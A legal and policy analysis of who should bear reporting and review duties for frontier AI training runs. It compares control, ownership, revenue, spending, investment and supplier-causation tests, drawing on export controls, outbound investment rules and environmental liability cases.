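Britain's split between duty and discretion would suit AI training rather well. It is fair to penalise a company for overlooking a numerical threshold, but harsh to penalise one for misjudging whether its influence was "material". The US investment rules also set a numerical threshold. Under eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, a foreign investor has a substantial interest in a US business if it holds 25% or more of the votes. An investor with exactly 25% would meet the US threshold but not the British one, which requires more than 25%.

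### Headquarters, ultimate parents and the 50 percent rule

A chip exporter has less information about a customer than a government does, since it usually can't make the customer hand over a shareholder agreement. Export controls therefore use facts that outsiders may be able to find. One is where a company, or the ultimate parent at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. US rules on chip exports already used this test before the remote access rule applied it to rented computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

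xAI's ultimate parent is SpaceX, and identifying it doesn't require studying board minutes. The test is less useful when a minority investor or a founder with special shares holds the power, because that investor or founder might not count as a parent company.

Ownership percentages are another substitute. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that the department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them certain US goods and technology. Until September 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company's legally distinct subsidiary only if the department listed the subsidiary too. In the Federal Register (2025), the department explained that listed companies could set up new companies to get around the restrictions, while officials kept adding names to the list.

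The department responded with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies, alone or together, directly or indirectly own at least 50%. The Treasury had long used the same threshold for financial sanctions.

Owning half of a company is evidence of power over it, but ownership and control don't always coincide. Under a Treasury sanctions regulation, OFAC's *31 CFR 546.412*, a company's property is not blocked solely because a sanctioned person leads the company or "otherwise exercises control". A sanctioned chairman with 10% of the shares could run the company without triggering the ownership rule. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule goes a little further, because it treats a significant minority stake or overlapping board membership as a red flag that calls for more checks. Commerce can add a company below 50% to the list by name,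 and a company above 50% can ask for an exclusion.

Exporters are strictly liable under the rule, so an honest mistake about ownership is no defence. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of its customer but can't find out how much, it must resolve the question, get a licence or find an exception that applies. The department expected this to be manageable because commercial vendors already check 50% ownership for Treasury sanctions. But the law firm Parker Poe says in *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) that no commercial tool adds up holdings across the different lists, and that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from collecting the ownership data. So even a single-number ownership test can be hard to apply to a private company abroad.

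The rule has barely been tested in practice. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, it was in effect for six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025. The department then suspended it for a year as part of a trade arrangement under which China was to license exports of rare earths and several other minerals. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

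### A chain that passes one test and fails the other

The department illustrates the rule with four companies. Companies A and B are on the Entity List. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%, together 50%, so the restrictions apply to C. C owns 50% of Company D, so they apply to D as well, even though A and B have a combined indirect interest of only 25% in D.

If A instead owns 34% of C, B still owns 15%, and C owns all of D, the listed companies together own 49% of C. The restrictions therefore do not apply to C or D, although A and B's combined interest in D has nearly doubled.

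Rights can make the mismatch worse. In the first chain, A and B have each signed an irrevocable agreement that prevents them from controlling C. In the second, A can approve C's budget and dismiss its managers, and through C it can replace the people who run D, a company that trains AI models.

| | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| A's and B's shares of C | 35% + 15% = 50% | 34% + 15% = 49% |
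| C's share of D | 50% | 100% |
| A's and B's combined interest in D | 25% | 49% |
| A's power over C | None | Approves the budget and dismisses managers |
| Does the Affiliates Rule apply to D? | Yes | No |
| Does A control D under the US investment definition? | No | Yes |

A government worried about A's influence over D's training runs should care far more about the second chain, which the ownership rule misses. A could also move cheaply from the first chain to the second by selling one percentage point of C and bargaining for better rights.

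Unusual ownership is common among AI developers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation took about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Under a 50% rule, the company would have had no parent, but under the US investment definition of control, the foundation would almost certainly have controlled it. A legislature could still use 50% as a starting presumption, because it is easy to check, if the law also covers smaller holders who can choose managers or approve budgets.

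### The objection from *Bestfoods*

American courts have been reluctant to hold a parent company liable for power it held but did not use. The leading case, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. In 1965 CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a wholly owned subsidiary to buy the plant, and the plant continued to pollute the surrounding soil and water. State officials eventually found thousands of leaking and exploding drums of waste. The federal government sued CPC and others for the cost of the clean-up under CERCLA, a 1980 statute that makes anyone who operated a polluting facility liable.

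The trial court held CPC liable, largely because CPC owned the whole subsidiary and had put its own people on the board and in senior posts. The Supreme Court unanimously set that approach aside. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a parent is directly liable as an operator only if it managed or directed the facility itself, and in particular its handling of hazardous waste or its compliance with environmental rules. Monitoring a subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies are normal for an investor and do not make the parent an operator. When someone works for both companies, courts presume that decisions made for the subsidiary are the subsidiary's own. (A parent can also be liable if it misused the subsidiary's separate legal status, for example to commit fraud.)

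The lower courts called their approach the "actual control" test, which is confusing because they looked at control over the subsidiary. The Supreme Court looked at control over the plant, which is much closer to asking who directs a training run.

G.R.D. Williams, a CPC employee, had no position at the subsidiary, but the trial court found that he issued directives on how it should respond to environmental regulators. The Supreme Court thought this was enough to raise the question of whether CPC had operated the plant through him, and sent the case back without answering it.

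The same distinction would work for AI. A parent company that approves its subsidiary's spending on computing power is acting like an investor. If the parent's own head of safety tells the subsidiary's engineers which dangerous-capability tests to leave out, the parent is acting more like CPC did through Williams. A court interpreting "trained, or initiated the training of" in SB 53 would probably reason this way, in which case merely having the power to direct a subsidiary would not make a parent a frontier developer.

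The objection to potential control is partly about fairness. People can invest in companies they don't supervise because the law normally limits what they can lose. If a parent had to answer for every run it could have stopped, it might also protect itself by interfering in technical decisions that the subsidiary's engineers understand better.

Defenders of potential control reasonably reply that liability for harm and a duty to report need different tests. CPC faced a share of a clean-up bill in the tens of millions of dollars for past pollution, and whether it is fair to make a company pay for harm depends on what the company did. But a report is useful if the company filing it has information that the government lacks, and a parent knows better than anyone what votes and vetoes it holds. The Court also relied heavily on Congress's silence in the 1980 statute about changing the ordinary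 limits on a parent's liability. A legislature that wants a different rule can write one, as the "whether or not exercised" wording shows.

This reply gets weaker as the duty gets heavier. If a parent faced fines of $1 million a day because its subsidiary wrote a bad safety plan, it would be in much the same position as CPC. It would have far less reason to complain if it were fined for hiding its own veto over the subsidiary's managers. So the government could reasonably require the parent to disclose what powers it holds over a developer and report any change in them. It should not require the parent to certify the safety of a model that the parent knows only from its subsidiary's presentations.

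Investment screening also suggests when the parent should file. The US and British systems mostly examine an investor when it acquires its stake, while lawyers are already working on the contracts. A law on AI training could likewise require a company to file when it gains power over a developer, and again before it uses that power to replace the people who made promises to the government. The parent would not need to file for every training run, and officials in the March example would have heard about the new chief executive before he started work.

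### Does the power to switch off a run count?

If control includes unused powers, a cloud provider that can cut off a customer, or a chip owner that can end a lease, might seem to control every large training run on its hardware.

The US investment definition partly supports this argument, because it covers power that comes from a contract and treats a veto as control even though a veto can only prevent things. In the example of the investor with 7% of the votes, the right to terminate the company's significant contracts was enough to count as control. For a developer with one main supplier of computing power, no contract is more significant than the one with that supplier. The supplier could threaten to end it unless the developer delayed a release or shared its research, and the developer might have to give in. A government that knew only about the developer's shareholders would miss the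 company with the most leverage over the developer.

But that investor could end the company's contracts with other people, while a cloud provider ends its own contract, as any supplier can. An electricity company, a landlord or a bank can also stop a training run, and a government would learn very little about who makes the decisions from a definition that covered all of them. And if the developer can find other machines, stopping a run only delays the model.

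Environmental law has dealt with a similar claim. During the Second World War, the US government regulated chromium production and controlled its distribution because chromium was critical to the war effort. Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020) reports that decades later, in *PPG Industries v. United States*, a federal appeals court applied *Bestfoods* and held that the government had not been an operator of the chromium plant at issue. Controlling a vital material and its distribution was therefore not the same as running the plant, and a supplier of computing power usually has less authority over its customers than a wartime government had.

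A supplier's power over a training run also depends on its contract. A right to withdraw machines on 90 days' notice, like the one Musk described for Anthropic, cannot stop a 30-day run that has already begun, and can only threaten the developer's later runs. A right to suspend service immediately is much stronger, but many suppliers would want one for unpaid bills, security breaches or court orders. If having that right made a supplier a controller, with all of a controller's duties, its lawyers might delete the clause, and the government would lose a way to stop a dangerous run in an emergency.

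A better test is whether the supplier can use its power to change what the developer trains. A right to cut off a customer that doesn't pay should not count, since the customer can remove the threat by paying. A right to suspend a run unless the supplier approves the model's design or safety tests should count, because it gives the supplier a say in the training itself. The hardest case is a supplier that can withdraw at any time from a developer with no other supplier. It has real leverage and could fairly be required to tell the government about its right to withdraw, but it still lacks the knowledge to seek approval for the model.

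The power to direct training does not matter when a duty concerns only what the supplier does with its own chips. According to National Law Review, the remote access rule requires the owner, operator or other party making the transfer to get authorisation if a foreign data centre starts serving restricted customers with chips it already has. This applies whether or not that party could have directed the customer's training.

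## Finance: the duty falls on whoever pays or invests

Finances are usually better documented than control, because developers keep accounts, lenders keep contracts, and auditors already read both. A law could use these records in three ways. It could count what a company itself spends or earns, cover a company that funds someone else's training, or attach duties to public money. For a Grok model trained on rented chips, the duty would fall on xAI under the first rule, on xAI's investors and perhaps its lenders under the second, and on nobody under the third unless a government had helped to pay.

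### Regulating the biggest spenders

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on advanced AI should regulate large developers rather than individual models that pass a compute threshold. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and would also consider counting only spending on computing power.

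Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the premise that training compute is a weak sign of danger. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The same month, OpenAI introduced o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models also improve when they compute for longer after training, which a measure of training compute doesn't count.

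The total is also hard to define for reasons beyond the disputes over repeated computation and teacher models. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to help invent a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a powerful new model below the threshold. Should the law cover the new model because of where its design came from? Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer such questions differently and companies to game the answers, though they don't claim the questions are unanswerable.

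Some risks have little to do with any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulating products one by one makes more sense for drugs than for AI models, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes that drug riskier. Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model, since the developer can report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or using.

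This is a good argument for duties that cover the whole company, but it doesn't settle what should trigger them. A law could impose company-wide duties on anyone who trains a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step. They argue that a high enough dollar trigger spares start-ups, saves officials' time, and should need less updating than a compute threshold because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The last claim looks doubtful. According to R&D World (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $47 billion in late May 2026. If spending grows nearly that fast, a fixed dollar figure will also go out of date quickly.

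Spending is also a better test for choosing which developers to regulate than for deciding who counts as a developer. The sample statute counts money spent on "any activity intended to develop or train" advanced models. A lawyer could try to stretch those words to cover Oracle's spending on a data centre for OpenAI, although the paper is plainly about developers. Legislatures have kept the requirement that a company train a model and added a financial test.

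### The dollar thresholds

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers still have some duties, including reporting incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, instead set a threshold of $100 million in total spending on computing power for training frontier models. The 2026 amendments replaced this with a revenue test like California's.

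*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes combining a compute test with a financial one. It would apply to a developer that trains models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research and development spending above $1 billion. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

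| Law or proposal | Money test | Compute test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Over $500 million gross revenue last year, with affiliates | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| RAISE as passed in 2025 (New York) | Over $100 million in total on training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, with a separate rule for models trained on a larger model's outputs |
| RAISE as amended in 2026 | Over $500 million revenue | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
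| SB 315 (Illinois) | Revenue, broadly on California's pattern | Separate definition of a frontier model |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Over $1 billion on AI research last year, or planned this year | None |
| Anthropic | Over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion on AI research | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |

Suppose a new laboratory spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money in a year, most of it on training one very large model, and sells nothing. New York's original wording would have treated it as a large developer. California's wording and New York's amended version would not, because the laboratory has no revenue. Anthropic's proposal would cover it through the research alternative. A revenue test can therefore miss a company that has a dangerous model but keeps it to itself and earns nothing from it.

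The argument for using revenue is that it shows what a company can afford. A business with $500 million in sales can pay for auditors and a compliance team, while a research group living on grants perhaps can't. This is a good reason to vary the cost of a duty with revenue, but not to excuse a company from telling the government about a large training run, since giving notice costs almost nothing.

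In Anthropic's version, the compute condition excludes companies that earn a lot from AI without training large models, such as a bank that builds services on someone else's model. But 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of the states' threshold, so narrowing the group would depend more on the money tests. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules it proposes. They would spare its smaller competitors, though they would not exempt Anthropic itself, whose announcement of a funding round in May 2026 (Anthropic (2026)) put its annualised revenue at over 90 times the proposed line. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company has since shared a draft federal bill, based on the framework, with members of Congress.

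All these tests would miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that regulating only the largest companies would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, and they say they have no very good answer to this. Anthropic thinks the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities. Until someone can measure those capabilities reliably, a dollar test mainly identifies the developers most likely to be at the frontier.

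### Accounting choices

Whether a developer passes a revenue threshold such as $500 million depends on which revenue the law counts. R&D World reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and that the company expected $10.9 billion in the second. The half-year total of $15.7 billion is a third of the annualised figure of about $47 billion. A developer growing just as fast at one-eightieth of the size would have an annualised figure of about $590 million in late May but actual revenue of about $196 million by the end of June. Under California's rule, which uses revenue from the previous calendar year, it could not become a large developer before January.

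When a developer sells through another company, its recorded revenue depends on which company accountants regard as the seller. If customers pay a cloud provider $600 million for access to a developer's model and the provider keeps 20%, the developer may record $600 million or $480 million, and only the larger figure exceeds $500 million. "AI-derived" revenue is even harder to measure, because a search engine that uses a model to rank results and place advertisements earns something from AI, but no invoice shows how much. California avoids this question by counting all gross revenue, though a conglomerate with a small AI laboratory then counts as large because of its other businesses.

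A developer's reported research spending depends partly on whether it buys or rents its chips. Suppose a developer spends $400 million a year on staff and data and needs $2.5 billion worth of chips. If it buys them and spreads the cost over five years, its accounts show $900 million a year. If it rents the same chips for $650 million a year, its accounts show $1.05 billion. Only the renter exceeds Anthropic's $1 billion threshold, although both could train the same model. If the statute instead counts cash when the developer pays it, the buyer spends $2.9 billion in the first year and $400 million in each of the next four.

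Casper and colleagues would leave hardware purchases and human labour out of development costs. That may be reasonable for measuring the cost of a particular model, but a legislature that used their definition to test company size would get a much smaller number. Their example of narrow counting is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. The figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3. Casper and colleagues would require itemised reports that an auditor could check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption.

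A developer could also divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as in banking and labour law, and that only a few businesses can credibly claim to be at the frontier. They are probably right that a crude split would be obvious. An honest disagreement about depreciation would be harder to spot, but a statute can prevent it by naming the accounting method.

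### Funding someone else's training

The case for making investors answer for a developer's training is strongest when the developer is abroad. The US government cannot make a company in Shanghai describe its models, but it can make an American investor in that company describe the investment. An investor may also bring more than cash. According to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the 2023 executive order behind the American rules on outbound investment was concerned partly with the intangible benefits that often come with American money and help companies succeed.

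The current rules, in the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), took effect on 2 January 2025. They require Americans to notify the Treasury of some investments in AI, chip and quantum-computing companies from China, Hong Kong and Macau, and prohibit others. Foreign-investment screening works in the other direction, protecting American companies from foreign buyers.

For AI, the rule depends on a system's purpose and the computing power used to train it. An investor must notify the Treasury if the Chinese company develops a system trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The rule prohibits the investment above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10²³ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁵ in about 290. Whatever the amount of training compute, the rule also prohibits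 investment in a company that develops AI it intends for military or mass-surveillance use, and requires notice for systems intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots.

An investor is unlikely to know how many operations a Chinese developer has used, so much depends on how the rule defines knowledge. The definition includes actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability, and reason to know. The Treasury judges an investor by what a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have uncovered. It considers which questions the investor asked, whether they sought written assurances and checked public databases, and whether they deliberately avoided finding out. Evasive answers from the developer count as a warning sign. If an investor learns only afterwards that the rule covered a deal, they have 30 days to tell the Treasury.

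The form of the funding matters as much as the amount.

| Deal with a Chinese developer above a threshold | Does the current rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Buying unlisted shares, or notes that convert into shares | Yes |
| Ordinary loan | No |
| Loan with a share of profits or a right to appoint directors | Yes |
| Loan secured on the developer's shares | Not when the lender makes it, but generally yes if the lender later takes the shares |
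| Passive stake of up to $2 million in a fund | No |
| Larger passive stake in a non-US fund that the investor knows is likely to invest in Chinese AI | Yes, if the fund makes such a deal and has not promised to keep the investor's money out of it |
| Publicly traded shares | No, unless they carry more than standard minority protections |

Treating loans differently from shares is reasonable if the concern is influence and expertise, because an ordinary lender brings little of either. It makes less sense if the concern is that the money pays for training, because a developer can buy the same chips with a $1 billion loan as with $1 billion from selling shares.

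The rule also covers some companies that don't develop AI themselves. A company is covered if it has a board seat, an ownership interest or contractual power in a Chinese AI developer, and if such developers account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. A holding company whose only substantial business is an AI laboratory in Beijing would meet this test wherever it was headquartered.

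A notification is due within 30 days after the deal closes. It describes the price, the investor's shares and board seats, the commercial reason for the deal, and what the investor knows about the target's products and customers. The Treasury therefore learns much more about the relationship than about any training run. In about 21 months it received around 100 notifications for chips and AI together. The number may be small because investors are staying away from China or because some are not filing, and the Treasury has said it is watching for unreported investments.

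### From thresholds to a general ban

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Act extended the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) gives 13 March 2027 as the deadline for final regulations.

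The Treasury's October 2026 proposal would abandon the FLOP thresholds and prohibit covered investments in any Chinese developer of an AI system. The proposal uses the term "super intelligence", but its definition is not limited to powerful models. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's explanation that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". A company that built a product on someone else's model would count as a developer, and a holding company might too, even if it only gave "high-level oversight" to an affiliate's AI work. Holland & Knight expect the ban to reach most companies based in China with an AI-enabled product.

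The Treasury's explanation supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about compute thresholds, but they want to concentrate on a handful of very large companies, while the Treasury would cover robot makers and small software firms. A ban this broad is easy to apply because investors no longer have to find out how many operations went into a model. If a domestic duty to report training used the same definition, it would overwhelm officials with filings about products that involved hardly any training.

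The proposed rule would still leave out most lending. It covers debt only if the debt carries shareholder-like rights (National Law Review, *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program*, 2026), and it adds exceptions for bank lending and underwriting (National Law Review, *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The treatment of holding companies is less clear. JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions* reads the COINS Act as replacing the revenue and spending test with a 50% ownership test, but National Law Review reports that the proposal keeps the earlier test. Covington (2025) thinks Congress gave the Treasury some flexibility to resolve such inconsistencies. The 2024 rule remains in force until a new one replaces it, and the Treasury is taking comments on the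 proposal until 7 December 2026.

Copying the outbound investment rule for investment in American developers would produce many redundant filings. Anthropic's May 2026 round, for example, raised $65 billion and had four lead investors. If each investor had to file a notice, officials would receive many descriptions of a company they could already contact directly. One filing by Anthropic listing its investors and their rights would be more useful. A duty on investors is worth having mainly when the developer is beyond the government's reach or has hidden its existence.

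### Public money

Duties attached to public money are simple to justify because taxpayers can set conditions on what they pay for. The government also has a contract with the recipient and can stop paying. A grant agreement for training a model could require notice before the training run, outside testing, and access for government researchers, without the need for a new regulator.

American environmental law shows how hard it is to decide when public funding makes a project a government action. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a "major Federal action" before they go ahead. The duty falls on the agency, although a private builder may have to wait for the study. Regulations issued in 1978 included in that term projects "entirely or partly financed" by agencies, so even a modest federal contribution could be used to argue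 for a review.

In 2023, Congress narrowed the definition of a major federal action to one subject to "substantial Federal control and responsibility". The definition excludes private projects with little or no federal funding, and those with little or no federal involvement whose outcome the agency cannot control. It also excludes loans, loan guarantees and other financial help, whatever their size, if the agency does not exercise sufficient control over how the recipient uses the money or over the effects of the project. Under President Trump's July 2025 order on permits for data centres, agencies presume that they lack substantial control of a qualifying project if federal help covers less than half its cost.

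Suppose the Department of Energy guarantees a loan for a data centre and checks only that the borrower can repay it. Under the approach Congress took in 2023, the guarantee would not subject the developer's training runs to review. If the department instead paid a developer to build a scientific model, approved the design and released each instalment after reading test results, it would be exercising control, so a review would follow. The payments would then be mostly evidence of control, which makes the finance test another version of the control tests.

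A legislature could still choose a pure funding test for AI. The test would be easy to administer for grants, because the agency knows whom it paid. But it would miss any developer that relied wholly on private investors, as the largest ones can. A developer with other sources of money could also avoid heavy conditions by turning the grant down. These gaps make public funding a poor basis for a general system of review, though it is a good reason to impose extra duties on the training runs it pays for.

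### When a lender becomes responsible: *Fleet Factors*

Congress faced a similar choice about private lenders in the 1990s. Swainsboro Print Works, a cloth-printing company in Georgia, raised cash against its customers' unpaid bills from a finance company called Fleet Factors, which also took a security interest in the plant and its equipment. Printing stopped in 1981, and Fleet later hired contractors to auction and remove some of the equipment. In 1984 federal inspectors found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos. The government spent nearly $400,000 dealing with them and sued Fleet, among others.

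CERCLA, the statute at issue in *Bestfoods*, protected a lender that held an interest in a property mainly as security, provided the lender did not participate in management. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court decided that a lender could lose this protection without running the plant from day to day. It could be liable if it took part in the company's financial management enough to show a "capacity to influence" the treatment of hazardous waste.

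The court reasonably argued that lenders facing the cost of pollution would investigate a borrower's waste practices before lending and charge careless borrowers more, and that borrowers would clean up to get cheaper loans. But the court may not have needed such a broad test, because the government alleged much more than an unused capacity. It said Fleet had decided when the company shipped goods and laid off workers, and had controlled access to the plant. Later the same year, another federal appeals court, in the *Bergsoe Metal* case, required at least some actual management before a lender could be liable.

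Banks complained that they could no longer tell which loans were safe. If monitoring a borrower's waste counted as influence, a cautious bank might monitor less or refuse the loan. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to reassure lenders with a rule in 1992, but a federal court struck it down in 1994 because the agency had no authority to decide who was liable. Congress settled the matter in 1996 with an amendment that defines participating in management as "actually participating" and excludes "merely having the capacity to influence" operations.

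Under the amendment, a lender whose borrower still has the property participates if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs substantially all of the operations, as a manager would. A lender may put environmental conditions in the loan, inspect the site, enforce the contract and give financial advice without becoming liable. It may also foreclose and keep the business running, as long as it tries to sell at the earliest reasonable time.

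For AI, the episode is good evidence against making financiers liable for training just because they have a vague power to influence it. The 1996 amendment is also a useful guide for loan contracts, because a lender should be able to require good security for model weights without becoming responsible for the model. The episode is much weaker evidence against reporting duties, because Fleet faced a bill for someone else's waste, while a reporting duty would only require a lender to disclose its own loan. Congress was also protecting lenders, who mostly want their money back. It did not exempt shareholders, who have different incentives if they gain when the developer moves faster.

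### A chip-leasing vehicle and a supplier's investment

xAI's chip-leasing vehicle for Colossus 2 is a convenient test case. As Bloomberg described the plan, the vehicle would raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and up to $12.5 billion in debt.

A test based on a company's own spending would cover xAI but should leave out the vehicle. The vehicle spends billions on chips, but it does no research and trains nothing, so it does not meet the first condition of any statute in the table of thresholds. The rent is xAI's expense, and if it repaid only the $20 billion over five years, it would come to $4 billion a year. xAI would then exceed Anthropic's research threshold even if it used the machines for training only a third of the time.

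If xAI were a Chinese company, a test modelled on the outbound rule would cover an American who bought $3 million of its unlisted shares but could miss $20 billion of financing. The vehicle owns no shares in xAI and only rents it equipment, while the vehicle's lenders receive interest and a claim on the chips. The outbound rule might cover this arrangement if the machines were in China, because it includes some purchases and leases of assets there. A government that wanted to know who was paying for computing power would have to name leases and equipment loans explicitly.

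Under the *Fleet Factors* approach, the vehicle and its lenders could be held responsible, because the power to take back the chips is a capacity to influence training. Under the 1996 approach, they very likely would not be. The amendment also treats some leases as loans if the owner did not originally select the leased facility and does not control its daily operation. The vehicle seems to fit that description, because it exists to buy the chips xAI wants. The lenders would lose this protection if their representatives began deciding which of xAI's models to train first.

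The environmental model fits AI least well at foreclosure. A lender that takes back chips can sell or rent them to someone else, and the government may want to know who gets them. A lender whose security includes the developer's other property might end up holding model weights. A bank can leave a fenced factory site alone for months while it looks for a buyer, but a thief could copy badly guarded weights in hours. So the lender should notify the government before it takes possession, and should have a duty to protect the weights from the moment it has them. The outbound rule similarly covers a lender's seizure of shares but not the earlier loan secured on them.

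Nvidia's investment in Anthropic is different because Nvidia also supplies the developer, through Microsoft. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which at the same time committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Some of Nvidia's money may therefore come back to it as sales.

If a law treated the $10 billion as Nvidia's own spending on AI research, it would count the same dollars twice, once when Nvidia bought the shares and again when Anthropic spent the proceeds. The law should count them only as Anthropic's spending, though Nvidia might still be covered for the models it trains itself. A funding test like the outbound rule's would cover Nvidia as a buyer of shares, but the conditions of the investment matter more than the amount. If Nvidia could hold back an instalment until Anthropic ordered more chips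 or started a larger run, it would have some influence over the training schedule that a passive fund with the same number of shares would not. The government could learn about such conditions by requiring the developer to disclose the terms of any large investment by a company that also supplies its computing power.

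## Causation: the duty falls on whoever knowingly makes the training possible

Under the causation test, a company that supplies the chips for a training run can have a review duty if it is close enough to the run and, in most versions, knows about it. Nvidia could therefore have a duty for a run on its chips even if it had never bought a share in any developer. The same applies to the companies that host the machines and rent them out.

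### Why suppliers should answer

A developer can keep its plans secret, but it can't train a large model without chips, electricity and a building, and few companies can provide these at the necessary scale. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, Fist (2024) compares the hold that the United States and a few allies have over advanced chips to the dollar's central role, which lets the US government track money laundering around the world. Yet he points out that American cloud providers had no official responsibility for what customers did with their services, even if a customer was helping a foreign military.

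The US government has jurisdiction over American suppliers, as it does over American investors, even when it has none over the developer. If a developer in Shanghai secretly rents a cluster in Malaysia, US officials can question the American company that sold the servers and the American engineer who maintains them. Suppliers also tend to know about a project early, since someone has to order the chips and connect the power well before training starts.

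There is also a moral argument for the causation test. A supplier that delivers machines despite having good reason to think they will train a model for a weapons programme has made a choice of its own. Under the actual-control test, it would owe no duty for that choice, because it does not direct the training.

The case is weaker when the customer can easily switch to another supplier. Fist expects that foreign companies could often replace American cloud providers, and that Washington may then do better to keep the customer with an American provider, where the government can monitor its activity. This is a reason to ask suppliers for reports before asking them to turn customers away.

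### Four steps from contribution to knowledge

The loosest kind of causation is "but-for" causation, which a company meets if the run would not have happened without it. In the Abilene case, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture the chips that Nvidia designs. Oracle, Crusoe, an electricity supplier and OpenAI come further down the chain. If any one of them had been missing, the run would not have happened as it did. The same is true of the company that makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, and of the technicians who repaired the cooling at Abilene after the winter weather. If but-for causation were enough, a great many companies would have to report a run they had never heard of.

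But-for causation can also cover too few companies. If Oracle had refused, OpenAI might have rented similar machines from someone else. Hardly any supplier is therefore a but-for cause of OpenAI training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP that year, even though nearly every supplier is a but-for cause of a specific run on specific machines in a given month. A statute should cover contributions to the run that took place and ignore what a rival might have supplied.

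Three further requirements can narrow the group. Closeness depends on how many independent decisions by other companies lie between the contribution and the run. Foreseeability depends on whether a reasonable company in the supplier's position would have expected such a run. Knowledge depends on what the supplier actually knew. The likely answers for a run at Abilene follow.

| Company | But-for cause? | Whose decisions lie in between? | Could it foresee large training runs? | Does it know of this one? |
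|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Yes | TSMC, Nvidia, Oracle, OpenAI | Yes | No |
| TSMC | Yes | Nvidia, Oracle, OpenAI | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Nvidia | Yes | Oracle, OpenAI | Yes | Knows the site and the user, perhaps not the run |
| Crusoe | Yes | Oracle, OpenAI | Yes | Probably knows that OpenAI trains models there |
| Oracle | Yes | OpenAI | Yes | Very likely |

The foreseeability requirement excludes nobody in the table, because everyone who sells equipment for AI data centres expects large training runs. Nearly all the exclusions come from the closeness and knowledge requirements.

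### Closeness: a railway in Utah

The Supreme Court has decided how far along a causal chain a federal agency must look when it reviews a project under the National Environmental Policy Act. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway out of Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin. An appeals court ruled that the board should also have considered the effects of more drilling at one end and more refining at the other. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Supreme Court reversed the ruling 8–0 on 29 May 2025. It held that the appeals court had not deferred enough to the board, and that the board did not have to study projects separate in time or place from the railway.

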